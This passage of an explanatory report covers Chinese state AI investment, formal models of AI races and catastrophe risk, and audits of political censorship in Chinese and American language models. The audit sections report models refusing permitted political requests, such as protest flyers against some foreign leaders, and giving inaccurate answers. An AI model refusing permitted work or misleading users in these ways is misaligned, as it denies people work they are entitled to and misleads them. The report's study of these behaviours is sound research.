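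The central government uses its own share to attract other investors. Xinhua Silk Road lists local governments, centrally owned state firms, financial institutions and private investors as the intended partners of the new national venture capital fund. By August 2026, according to Wang, the fund's three regional funds had signed more than 25 deals in fields including chips, quantum technology and AI.

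A made-up example shows how the layers work:

1. A central fund puts ¥100 million into a regional fund, and a province adds ¥100 million.
2. The regional fund puts ¥50 million into a city fund. The city adds ¥50 million from taxes and land sales, and banks, state-owned firms and private investors add another ¥100 million.
3. The city fund pays ¥20 million for 10% of a robotics start-up.

The regional fund owns a quarter of the city fund, and the central fund owns half of the regional fund. The central government has therefore supplied an eighth of the purchase price, or ¥2.5 million, and indirectly owns 1.25% of the start-up. The city has supplied ¥5 million and indirectly owns 2.5%. But the city fund is the registered shareholder, so its manager votes the whole 10%.

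This gives Beijing a lot of investment for its money but little say over individual firms. Many funds are also required or pressured to invest locally, which suits officials who want jobs and tax revenue in their own city. In Beraja and colleagues' data, 73% of the money from state funds passed through other funds first. The researchers had to trace four layers of ownership to link more than 90% of it to firms that make something.

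### Whom the funds choose, and who follows

The venture capital study covers 2000 to 2023 and is the source of the $184 billion figure for state investment in AI firms. It found that state funds choose firms with weaker records. On average, privately backed firms had produced three times as much software as state-backed firms at the time of investment.

By the end of 2023, the state-backed firms had increased their software output by around 500%, faster than the privately backed ones, but high percentage growth is easier from a low base. A firm that goes from 2 products to 12 grows by 500%, while one that goes from 6 to 30 grows by 400% but adds more than twice as many products. The privately backed firms still had more software in total. About 43% of the state-backed firms also received private money, so their growth can't be attributed to state money alone.

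State funds are also spread more evenly across the country than private funds, which cluster in the rich coastal provinces and are almost absent from some poorer ones. Those poorer provinces have a larger share of the country's state funds than of its AI firms, and state investors there have few private investors to displace.

Among the 4,115 AI firms with both state and private investors, the state invested first in about 71% of cases. Beraja and colleagues suggest that private investors treat a state investment as a sign that a firm is promising or fits future policy. Their best evidence is that private investment was more likely to follow when a state fund had chosen the firm directly than when the state money had arrived through another fund. The difference was largest for firms that had produced little software.

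However, the order of investment doesn't prove that state funds influence private investors. State funds may invest at an earlier stage, and so would come first even if private investors ignored them. Private investors may also value a firm's government connections more than the state's judgement of its technology. The study is descriptive and says more evidence is needed on whether the gains in innovation justify the cost, which SCCEI's summary also calls "unclear".

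### Does public money crowd out private money?

Public money "crowds out" private spending if it replaces what would have been spent anyway, and "crowds in" private spending if it leads to more. The Chinese venture capital market appears at first to show crowding out. Wang reports that deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8% of the value of Chinese venture deals in 2018 to about 20% in 2023. In 2024, state-owned capital made up 82% of the new money committed to venture funds.

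But the state's share rose partly because other investors pulled back. Wang attributes the foreign retreat to tension with the United States, including a 2023 American order that restricted investment in Chinese AI and chips. Kwan also lists China's tighter data rules and anti-monopoly policies among the reasons foreign investors cut back, in *China's VC/PE Market Transformed by the Rise of State-owned Capital*. By 2024 venture fundraising had fallen to its lowest level in almost a decade, so state funds were filling a gap that governments had helped to create. The state may have discouraged private investors more through regulation than through its own investments.

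Some state venture investment also replaced subsidies, so its growth is not all new support for industry. A 2014 reform of China's budget law made it harder for local governments to pay subsidies. Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, found that state venture deals increased rapidly from that year. A poster on the same research reports that prefectures that used subsidies 1% more before the reform made 0.38% more state venture investments after it.

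Firm-level evidence mostly points to crowding in, meaning that state funding increases private investment. *Government Venture Capital* (2026), which uses records from a large Chinese commercial bank, found that firms with state venture funding borrowed and invested more, while firms with private venture funding did not show the same pattern. The state-backed firms' suppliers and customers also seemed to benefit. The extra loans are weaker evidence of private confidence than they seem, because the state owns most of China's large banks and lenders may expect it to rescue firms it partly owns.

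A study of 280 Chinese cities over 20 years, summarised on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), gives a less favourable result. State venture funds raised early-stage investment but appeared to reduce entrepreneurship overall, measured by the formation of new firms (ECGI, *The Hidden Tradeoff in Public Venture Capital*). The proposed explanation is that capital rushes into the industries the government favours and leaves others short. But a city may set up a fund because its economy is already slowing, which could also explain why fewer firms form. New firms also vary enormously in quality, so fewer of them could still produce more innovation.

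The two kinds of result are compatible. Researchers who follow funded firms can measure those firms' growth, but not the loss of, say, a restaurant-software company that nobody founded because local investors wanted robots. *AI-tocracy* found no harm to facial recognition firms without contracts, but it didn't look at other industries. *Data-intensive innovation and the State*, the 2021 working paper on police contracts by Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, warned that state demand for surveillance AI could promote growth while distorting innovation and drawing resources away from other uses.

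None of these studies measures how much companies spend on research. The closest evidence comes from outside AI. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen compared defence research budgets across rich countries and found that companies spent more of their own money on research when governments funded more research. This makes it less likely that state funding generally displaces company spending. The result may not carry over to AI if companies and public laboratories are competing for the same few researchers and chips, because extra money would then mostly raise wages and chip prices.

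### Waste, and the case for tolerating it

Wang notes that about 80,000 Chinese AI companies closed in the two years before her August 2026 article, which investors cite as evidence of a bubble. Whether that is a high number depends on how many firms there were. The venture capital study found about 1.4 million registered firms whose business descriptions mentioned AI or related terms such as robotics and big data. If the two counts use similar definitions, about 6% of firms closed in two years, which is not alarming for young companies. State funds had invested in only 9,623 AI firms by 2023, so most of the firms that closed had probably never received state venture money.

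Other evidence of waste is stronger. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* describes widespread corruption and financial waste in the state semiconductor funds that preceded the national AI fund, although it argues that China has since changed its approach. Chinese officials also acknowledge problems. *China Issues First National Framework for Gov't Investment Funds* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the framework aims to stop regions from wasting resources and duplicating each other's investments. In earlier guidelines, described in KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*, officials asked for longer review periods and more tolerance of failure, and told governments to stop setting up funds solely to attract businesses to their area.

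Wang replies to the critics that China also used state capital to build its solar panel and electric car industries. Those industries received money faster than they could use it, and many firms failed, but the survivors became world leaders.

Solar panels and electric cars are real precedents, but they are also two of Chinese industrial policy's greatest successes. Results in chips are more mixed. Wang credits the state's semiconductor fund with building national champions, but after three rounds of funding since 2014, Chinese AI chips still lag behind Nvidia's. Competition among many manufacturers also lowers the cost of solar panels, whereas training a frontier model requires a very large number of chips in one place, which spreading support across dozens of cities makes harder.

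For the same reason, the most serious complaint may be about chips rather than money. RAND calls China's allocation of AI chips to companies inefficient and wasteful, though it expects state support to help the industry overall. American export controls make advanced chips that sit idle in the wrong data centre harder to replace than wasted money, and solar manufacturers never faced a comparable limit on their main input.

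### Industry's share of AI research

State support goes to a field where companies already do most of the largest-scale work. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, when its models were on average 29 times as large as those from universities.

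Stanford HAI's AI Index has since found the same pattern in a broader group of models. Companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, up from about 60% in 2023. Universities still led in highly cited research, so industry dominates most where computing costs are highest.

These figures don't explain the trend. Companies may have drawn researchers away from universities, or researchers may have left because public budgets couldn't pay for the computers they needed. Either way, some public spending now supports company research indirectly, by training people whom companies then hire. A comparison of public and private laboratories would miss that contribution.

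### Why the frontier is hard to study this way

The Chinese studies average over hundreds or thousands of firms, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. To measure how much state support helped DeepSeek, if at all, researchers would need to compare it with several similar companies that had no such support, and there are hardly any. The data also predates the national AI fund, since the contract data ends in 2019 and the venture data in 2023. If the fund's investments take three years to show results, as the police contracts did, the first useful figures will arrive around 2028.

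Both contract studies compare firms within the same period, so they cannot measure anything that affects all the firms equally. This leaves out part of what analysts of an AI race would most like to know. In its 2017 plan, the Chinese government told every investor, official and student in the country that AI was a national priority. If this raised the output of all AI firms by the same amount, the studies would show no effect.

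The result on government data also does not transfer easily to language models. Police forces hold street video that companies cannot collect themselves, but language models learn mostly from text, much of it publicly available. Language model developers are more often short of chips than of data.

When governments cannot give computing time to every laboratory that applies, they could make better evidence possible by allocating some of it by lottery, or by letting researchers compare applicants who just qualified with those who just missed out. Researchers would then have to test what the resulting models can do, because a count of registered software gives a frontier model the same weight as a program that counts shoppers.

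## Formal models: how funding alters a race

Too few companies train frontier AI systems for a statistical study to show how state money affects a race between them. Economists and political scientists use formal models instead. They specify what each racer wants and can do, then work out what follows. The conclusions depend on the assumptions, but readers can change an assumption and check whether a conclusion still holds.

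### The Armstrong model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so if the winner's safety level is 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%, however careful the other teams were.

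A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Enmity in this sense also depends on how bad a disaster would be. Suppose a government values winning at +10, losing safely at 0 and disaster at −10. Losing safely is halfway between the other two, so enmity is 0.5. If the government later values disaster at −90, enmity falls to 0.1, even though the government dislikes its rival as much as before.

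Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth almost s − Δ to the follower. Conceding is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower values that success at 1 − e. The follower is indifferent when the two are equal:

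s − Δ = s(1 − e), so s = Δ/e

Armstrong and colleagues give the leader's safety as its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were more careful than this, the follower would gain by overtaking. If it were less careful, it would be taking risks it didn't need to take to win.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. Overtaking would give the follower 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and conceding would give it 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If enmity is only 0.25, the leader's safety is 0.8 and both options are worth 0.6 to the follower. Halving enmity cuts the risk of disaster from 60% to 20%. The follower loses the race in both cases, but the leader takes risks because the follower might overtake it.

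### What the teams know

The full model has any number of teams, with capabilities drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than skipping precautions. Armstrong and colleagues consider three cases: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows all of them. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

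| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that doesn't know it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has less reason to take risks. More enmity raises the danger here, and so do more teams, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. At a μ of 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is then 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

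The effect of information also depends on how decisive a small lead is. In the Armstrong model, the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), a small lead raises the chance of victory without guaranteeing it. The paper found that public information is safer than private information except when a small lead is highly decisive. Rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close.

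### What state money changes

Funding affects the race most directly through capability. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the Armstrong model, defines capability as how quickly a team could develop AI without precautions, given its talent, money and other resources. State funding can also change the number of teams and how much they mind losing (their enmity). The table applies the formula to made-up changes, starting from a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, with all capabilities known.

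| What the money does | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Strengthens the second team | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Strengthens the leader | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Creates a team behind the second | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Creates a team halfway between the two | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Makes the contest national | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Merges the top two teams, with the third 0.4 behind the leader | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

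When teams know each other's capabilities, a new team matters only if it gets close to the leader. China's brain-inspired language models score far below frontier models, so by this reasoning they don't yet put pressure on the leading laboratories. But if nobody knows who is ahead, a new team can raise the danger as soon as it enters the race.

Funding the second team is most dangerous when it produces a tie. If funding raised that team's capability by 0.5, its deficit of 0.2 would become a lead of 0.3, and the new leader's safety would be 0.6. Under the formula, safety therefore improves when whoever is ahead gets money or whoever is behind is held back, provided that enmity doesn't change, though it probably would. If export controls widened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall slightly, from 0.4 to 0.375.

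State programmes can raise enmity because governments often justify them by pointing to a foreign rival, as they did in the 1980s. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. A government may see losing the race as a threat to national security, whereas a company that loses to a competitor can still sell other products.

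Merging teams lowers the danger only if rivals don't respond. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* predicts that a merger would reduce racing between Western projects but finds its effect on the race with China unclear, because China might also speed up. Suppose two American laboratories have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, a Chinese one has 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety is 0.2. If the American laboratories merge and keep a capability of 0.9, their lead grows to 0.3 and safety rises to 0.6. If the merger also turns the race into a national contest and raises enmity to 1, safety is only 0.3. If China then merges its laboratories and closes the gap to 0.1, safety falls to 0.1, half its level before the American merger.

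Governments can also fund research in which skipping precautions saves little time, as Armstrong and colleagues recommend. In their model, this means a higher μ. With two teams, full information and enmity of 1, raising μ from 1 to 2 cuts the risk of disaster from 67% to 42%. A state-directed programme is well placed to do this because it chooses the research topics, though officials would need to know which topics qualify.

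### When more safety research or a closer race has the opposite effect

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe show in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that public money for safety research may not reduce the risk of a disaster. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time and decide when to use it and which version to use. Choosing a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both states.

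Suppose a state prefers a weak version with a 2% risk of disaster to a powerful one with a 20% risk. Safety research then cuts the powerful version's risk to 10%. If the state switches as a result, the actual risk rises from 2% to 10%. Further research can reduce it again, but the world ends up safer than it was at the start only if the risk falls below 2%. Stafford and colleagues call this effect risk compensation. They find that when enmity is low, safety research has to achieve more before it reduces the overall risk.

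They also reach a different conclusion about close races. If two states are highly hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard may gamble on a risky version because it expects to lose otherwise. Helping it catch up then lowers the risk of disaster. If hostility is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance even if it gambles, the race is safer when the laggard stays behind. The effect of funding a laggard depends on how hostile the rivals are, but greater enmity never lowers the risk of disaster in this model.

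Some experimental evidence supports the idea that competitors who fall behind take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people's position in the race and their opponents' behaviour influenced how safely they played. But the races were short, and each player risked only a private loss, not a disaster for everyone. The main findings also came from exploratory analysis, which makes them less reliable than results from tests planned in advance.

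### When a public project makes the race safer

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total among more firms makes each devote a larger share to speed. A government project that puts safety first could have the opposite effect by encouraging its private competitors to be more cautious, according to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work.

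In the same model, subsidies that give each firm more money always make AGI arrive sooner. If there are few firms, the money also lets them spend more on safety, so AGI is less likely to be disastrous when it arrives, but if there are many, the extra money increases that risk. With many firms, each one races even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good, because a disaster caused by a rival would hurt it anyway.

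Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less optimistic about restraint by a single laboratory, because in his model, when one laboratory slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow only part of the way. In his main example, three racing laboratories pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from another group's scenario, so the results are not forecasts but show how much coordination could matter under those assumptions.

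### Short and long races

In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), teams race in pairs towards a prize and choose strategies by copying those that have earned more, rather than by calculation. Safe teams move at speed 1. Unsafe teams move at a higher speed, s (here speed, not safety), but have a probability p of a setback in which they lose everything they have gained.

In a short race, the final prize matters most. If both teams are unsafe, they finish s times as fast but each has a probability p of a setback, so each team's prize per year is s(1 − p) times what it would be if both were safe. Both are better off safe when s(1 − p) is less than 1. For teams that are 50% faster when unsafe, that requires a setback risk above 33%.

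Safe behaviour spreads only at a much higher risk of a setback, above about 78%. When opponents are an equal mix of safe and unsafe teams, a safe team wins half the prize against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team wins the whole prize against a safe team and half against another unsafe one. Unsafe teams therefore win three times as much on average, and 1.5 times as fast, so safe teams do better only if an unsafe team's chance of avoiding a setback is below 1 in 4.5. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe behaviour spreads even though all teams would be better off safe.

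Below 33%, Han and colleagues find that unsafe development gives the best collective result and that regulation could do harm. That conclusion shouldn't be applied to disasters that affect everyone, because their measure of welfare is the developers' average gain and leaves out the losses of people who never joined the race.

In a long race, the income from each step matters more than the final prize, and safe strategies do better. Public funding could therefore make a race safer by paying teams steadily for intermediate results, as long as reviewers check how the teams achieved them. A large prize for finishing first would make the race less safe.

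### One winner and a finish line

The Armstrong model has one winner and a clear finish, but real AI companies release one model after another, and several can profit at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the benefits of winning may be overestimated and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the Armstrong model, a smaller prize is equivalent to lower enmity, because a team loses less when a rival wins without causing a disaster.

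*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line. Two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Suppose profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race and by 10% if they keep pace with safety research. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, both firms earn more by keeping pace once that risk exceeds about 10% a year. The threshold is high because the firms count only their own lost profits.

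Even above such a threshold, each firm may race because it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when risk is low and restrain themselves when it is high, while either outcome can be stable in between. Their firms can respond to each other, unlike the teams in the Armstrong model, and this changes the value of information. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so restraint is harder to sustain. Secret state programmes would have the same effect if the model applies to countries, as Fudenberg and Koh think it might.

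Sharing research has a similarly mixed effect. In the Armstrong model, two teams with equal capability and any enmity take no precautions. Gan finds that if every laboratory published its findings about AI capabilities immediately, they would all slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead by working faster. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, so open research may make rivals equally capable without removing their incentive to race.

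### Trading safety for speed

In the Armstrong model, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. Gan's example suggests that the loss can be smaller. Halving the share of computing that goes to capability research, from 50% to 25%, delays the end of the dangerous period only from 18 to about 22 months. The supply of computing keeps growing, so a slower laboratory has more of it when it reaches each stage.

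Delay improves safety in Gan's example because safety research continues and makes later systems less dangerous. But if the danger came only from the use of existing systems, and the extra time produced no useful safety knowledge, a slower race would expose people to that danger for longer. Public funding for safety research can therefore determine whether slowing down is worthwhile, despite risk compensation.

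### States as single actors

Many models treat the United States and China as two players that each choose how much risk to take. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let each state either race, with safety set at 85%, or pause. If leaders fear disaster enough, pausing is in each state's own interest. If they fear it somewhat less, both states may prefer pausing together to racing together, but still race because neither trusts the other. When the two are almost level and the fear of losing is stronger, they race regardless.

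This assumes that a state can order its laboratories to pause. Governments fund only part of the work, and companies decide how carefully to train and test their own models within whatever rules apply. American laboratories also race against one another, so competition at home could keep them moving fast even if the US government wanted to slow down. Cities and companies in China compete too, and it is disputed whether the central government is racing to AGI.

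### Different technical routes

The models above mostly measure progress on a single scale. If one team scaled up language models and another built spiking networks, it would be harder to say who was ahead. Armstrong and colleagues note that teams that don't know which route leads to powerful AI are in effect ignorant of their own capabilities, which is the safest case in the model. This safety benefit would disappear if one route began to work clearly better than the others.

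Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show another way different routes could help. Two firms choose whether to release a system early, before they know whether it is safe. If tests would reveal any danger in time, the only reason to release early is to gain extra market share, which matters only if the rival's system is also safe enough to compete later.

Suppose each of two rival systems has a 50% chance of being safe. Both are safe half the time if they are so alike that they share faults, but only a quarter of the time if their faults are independent, which halves the expected gain from moving first. Choi and colleagues conclude that a race to the bottom is more likely when rivals use similar technology. State support for a different kind of AI could therefore reduce the pressure to release systems early, even if it added another team to the race.

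Different routes to advanced AI also mean more ways to fail. If two identical systems share a 10% chance of a dangerous fault, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 10%. If the systems differ and each has an independent 10% chance, that figure rises to 19%. Safety methods developed for language models also might not work on a spiking network, in which case researchers would have to divide their time between the two.

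How much of this applies to China's brain-inspired AI depends on how much its systems differ from conventional models. The Chinese Academy of Sciences built SpikingBrain by converting Alibaba's ordinary Qwen models, so it probably inherited many of their faults. A spiking model trained from scratch, or an agent that learned mainly by acting in a simulated world, would be more independent.

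## Audits and rules: whose values funders put into AI

A government might feel more enmity towards a rival, in the Armstrong model's sense, if it expected the rival's AI to reflect the rival's politics. Researchers can partly test that expectation by asking Chinese and American language models the same political questions. Chinese models refuse to answer far more of them and repeat more of the Communist Party's positions. American models have also absorbed some of the Chinese state's views, even though China neither funds nor regulates their developers.

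### Rules on what models may say

China was among the first countries to regulate generative AI. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before releasing the service. In 2024, 238 services completed the filing.

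Enforcement continues after release. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment account of audits in which the regulator's teams mainly checked whether models gave "appropriate" answers to politically sensitive questions. The regulator also ran a campaign against AI misuse from April to July 2025 and reported that BaiChuan, a language model company, had stopped using questionable data sources, and that other companies had become more accurate at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

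These rules apply no matter who funded the model. DeepSeek took no outside investment until 2026, but it has to satisfy the same regulator as a partly state-owned company. An audit of DeepSeek's answers therefore tests Chinese regulation more than state funding. The Measures also have aims common elsewhere, such as protecting privacy and public safety, so not every refusal by a Chinese model is political.

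The United States influences the values in AI models through government purchasing. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order's main example of a distorting ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion. The order covers only government purchases, so a company can sell a different model to everyone else without approval. It also lets suppliers comply partly by disclosing the instructions and tests behind their models. This gives the American government much less control than the Chinese Measures give Beijing. Still, officials judge whether a model is neutral enough to buy, and because a separate government version costs money, a company may prefer to adjust the model it sells to everyone.

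Companies also choose values for their models. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a "Model Spec". Both describe how the models should behave, including on disputed political questions. Customers who dislike a company's choices can switch to another company's model, and someone with the right skills can retrain a model whose weights are open. But the public doesn't vote on these documents, and a company that wants to avoid controversy may make its models more timid than most users would like. Companies also tend to evaluate their own models. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a Fortune article, reports that Anthropic gave Claude 94% on its own evaluation of political even-handedness.

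### What Chinese models refuse to answer

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked, and events censored on Chinese social media. They normally asked each model every question 100 times, in separate conversations, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

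When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models, from OpenAI and Meta, refused 0% to 2.8% of the time.

Some models answered but gave none of the key facts. Pan and Xu counted such answers as completely inaccurate, for example when a model failed to mention that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and 6–10% for OpenAI's models. The scoring method agreed with human judges only 83% of the time, so small differences mean little, but DeepSeek's rate is too high to dismiss. Missing information probably explains some of the errors. For example, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on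 nuclear weapons technology.

A false answer may do more harm than a refusal, because the reader has no sign that anything is missing. Censorship can also affect harmless requests. For example, DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

To test whether Chinese models are worse at answering questions on any subject, Pan and Xu looked separately at their 30 least sensitive questions, on topics that Chinese search engines cover openly. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions, so general weakness can't explain most of the overall gap.

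Of the Chinese models, ChatGLM refused least often, and it is the only one with academic origins. This is weak evidence against the idea that public institutions produce the most obedient AI. But the tested version of ChatGLM was also released before the 2023 Measures took effect, while the other three models were released afterwards. Either difference could explain its behaviour, and one model is too few to separate the two explanations.

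The US government has run its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that the test used 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, in one set of results, DeepSeek V3.1 followed misleading Party talking points in 12% of its Chinese answers and 5% of its English ones. The fourfold difference therefore starts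 from a low base, since the model usually didn't repeat the Party's position.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) found a wider gap between languages. Answers from Kimi, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its question list by then, so these scores can't be compared with the earlier ones for DeepSeek V3.1.

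President Trump's AI Action Plan gave CAISI's auditors a political assignment of their own, to evaluate Chinese models. South China Morning Post's *Tech war* notes that the plan specifically called for checking alignment with state narratives, and that the DeepSeek report called Chinese systems "adversary AI". The Commerce Secretary then cited the findings as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". This doesn't make the scores wrong, and Pan and Xu's university study points the same way. But a test only for Chinese propaganda can't show whether American models favour American official positions.

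The content rules don't seem to have held Chinese developers back much in the race for capability. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, an early assessment, found that the best Chinese chatbots came close to ChatGPT on questions that didn't trigger censorship. CAISI judged Kimi the most capable Chinese model when it was released, although its answers in Chinese were among the most censored.

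### How Chinese state media reaches American models

Chinese state media can influence a model without its developer's help, because developers train models on text from the open web. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this process in six linked studies in *State media control influences large language models*.

The researchers first searched CulturaX, an open collection of training text with about 189 million documents in Chinese. About 3.1 million of these (1.64%) shared long passages with articles that the Party had scripted or had distributed through its study app. That is about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain leaders or political institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the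 copied text.

To measure how such text affects a model, the team then took Llama 2, an open model from Meta originally trained on little Chinese text, and trained it further on scripted news. After only 6,400 articles, it gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model nearly 80% of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text and unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers also made its answers more favourable, but by less. The original model described China as an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, its answer was that China was a democratic country and not an autocracy.

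Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can repeat that experiment on their models. Waight and colleagues instead asked the models the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which was which, and judged the answer originally written in Chinese more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, as expected by chance. In a larger test judged by an AI model, the figure was 69% for Claude Sonnet and 88% for the bigger Claude Opus.

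The pattern extends beyond China. The team examined 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its main language's speakers. The less free a country's press, the more favourably the models described its government in that language compared with English. This is a correlation, and other features of unfree countries could contribute to it, but the Llama experiment shows that state media alone can produce such an effect.

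Most of the models in these tests are now old. Messing, one of the team, repeated the main audits on 2026 models and found that every one still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English. In both languages, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of nine models. Waight and colleagues disclose that Messing accepted a job at Google DeepMind, a competitor of DeepSeek, after the original paper was accepted, but the rerun's code and data are public, so anyone can check it. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) used software that separates censored from uncensored Chinese text with 91% accuracy, and found signs of Chinese censorship in every model it evaluated.

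### American models that refuse to criticise foreign rulers

The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about content, tested ten AI models for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026). One was Meta's, and the others came from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In March 2026 the Board's researchers sent the models seven kinds of political request about ten places, five with strictly enforced laws against criticising rulers and five without. They collected 13,524 answers, all to English prompts sent from Australia, where none of those laws applies.

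Two of the requests, for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick, asked for critical material. On average the models refused 34% of these requests for the restrictive countries and 14% for the freer ones. The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* names Claude, Llama and DeepSeek among the models that caused the gap. The table, based on figures Osmonbekov reports, shows how many times out of five each model refused to write a flyer against a particular leader. A dash means she gives no figure.

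| Target of the flyer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | – | 0 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Prime minister of Japan | 2 | – | 0 | 0 |
| President of Chile | 1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
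| King Charles III, Britain | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

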